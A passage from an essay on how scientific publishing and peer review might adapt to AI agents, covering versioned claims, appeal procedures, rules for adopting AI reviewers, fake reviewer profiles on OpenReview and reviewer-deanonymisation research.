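Claims with numbered versions should stay useful for a similar reason. Törnberg wants the scientific record to separate the fact that a claim appeared from its current standing, and to link each correction to later work that relied on the claim. Both changes would help whether a person or an agent finds the error. Held-out data will also remain necessary, although somebody will have to keep replacing the questions.

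The evidence for appeals comes from much older institutions. Some of the communities that Ostrom studied had managed a shared resource for centuries. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) summarises what the lasting ones tended to have in common. Most people affected by the rules could help change them, the monitors were accountable to the users, penalties matched the seriousness of the offence, and people could settle disputes quickly and cheaply.

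It was also clear who belonged to these communities. A journal open to agents may lack that clarity, and one operator could easily file thousands of appeals. The journal should therefore preserve the right to appeal but allow the procedure to change. It might start with free appeals and later require a deposit, or limit the number of appeals for each verified operator.

Gusev and Bernal Neira want institutions to decide now what they will do if, for example, agents become as reliable as expert reviewers. A conference could announce that an AI review will replace one of its three human reviews once AI reviewers have caught as many errors as experts in two successive trials. This rule doesn't mention a particular model, so it would still make sense in 2030, as long as the conference keeps its test papers secret and up to date.

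### How OpenReview has aged

Little of today's infrastructure is old enough to test such predictions. The best candidate for a test is OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use to manage submissions and reviews, but researchers have published little about how well its design has lasted.

The identity checks in AI conference peer review no longer reliably keep out fake reviewers. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (2025) reports that investigators found 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities. A dishonest researcher would create a profile with someone else's name, affiliation and publications, but with an email address the researcher controlled. They would then sign up as a reviewer, try to get assigned to their own papers and recommend accepting them. Some created several profiles.

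All 94 profiles had passed OpenReview's email check, in which someone clicked a link sent to the profile's address. This proved that the person could read the email, but not that they were the researcher whose name they used. People set up these profiles, so the check was too weak even for the users it was designed for. An agent could set up far more of them.

OpenReview's public records have been more useful. ICLR publishes its reviews there, so when AI reviewing became common, Baumann and colleagues could compare AI and human reviews across a whole conference. The site's founders probably didn't plan for this use.

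Those records also create a privacy risk that may grow as AI improves. *ECHO* (2026) tests whether software can match an anonymous review to a paper by the same person, which would help identify the reviewer. It uses reviews from F1000, a publishing platform where reviewers' names are public, so the researchers could check the matches. They first removed names, affiliations and other obvious clues from the reviews. They regard their results as evidence of a real privacy risk.

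There is some evidence that anonymity is worth protecting. Zong and Zhang cite a randomised trial that found small benefits from keeping reviewers anonymous to each other during discussion, and an ICLR incident report on the risks that followed when identities became known. *ECHO* recommends that conferences consider what someone could learn by combining several documents before deciding what to publish and when. A conference could, for instance, keep full reviews in a private archive for researchers and release less to the public, though it can't do much about reviews that are already online.
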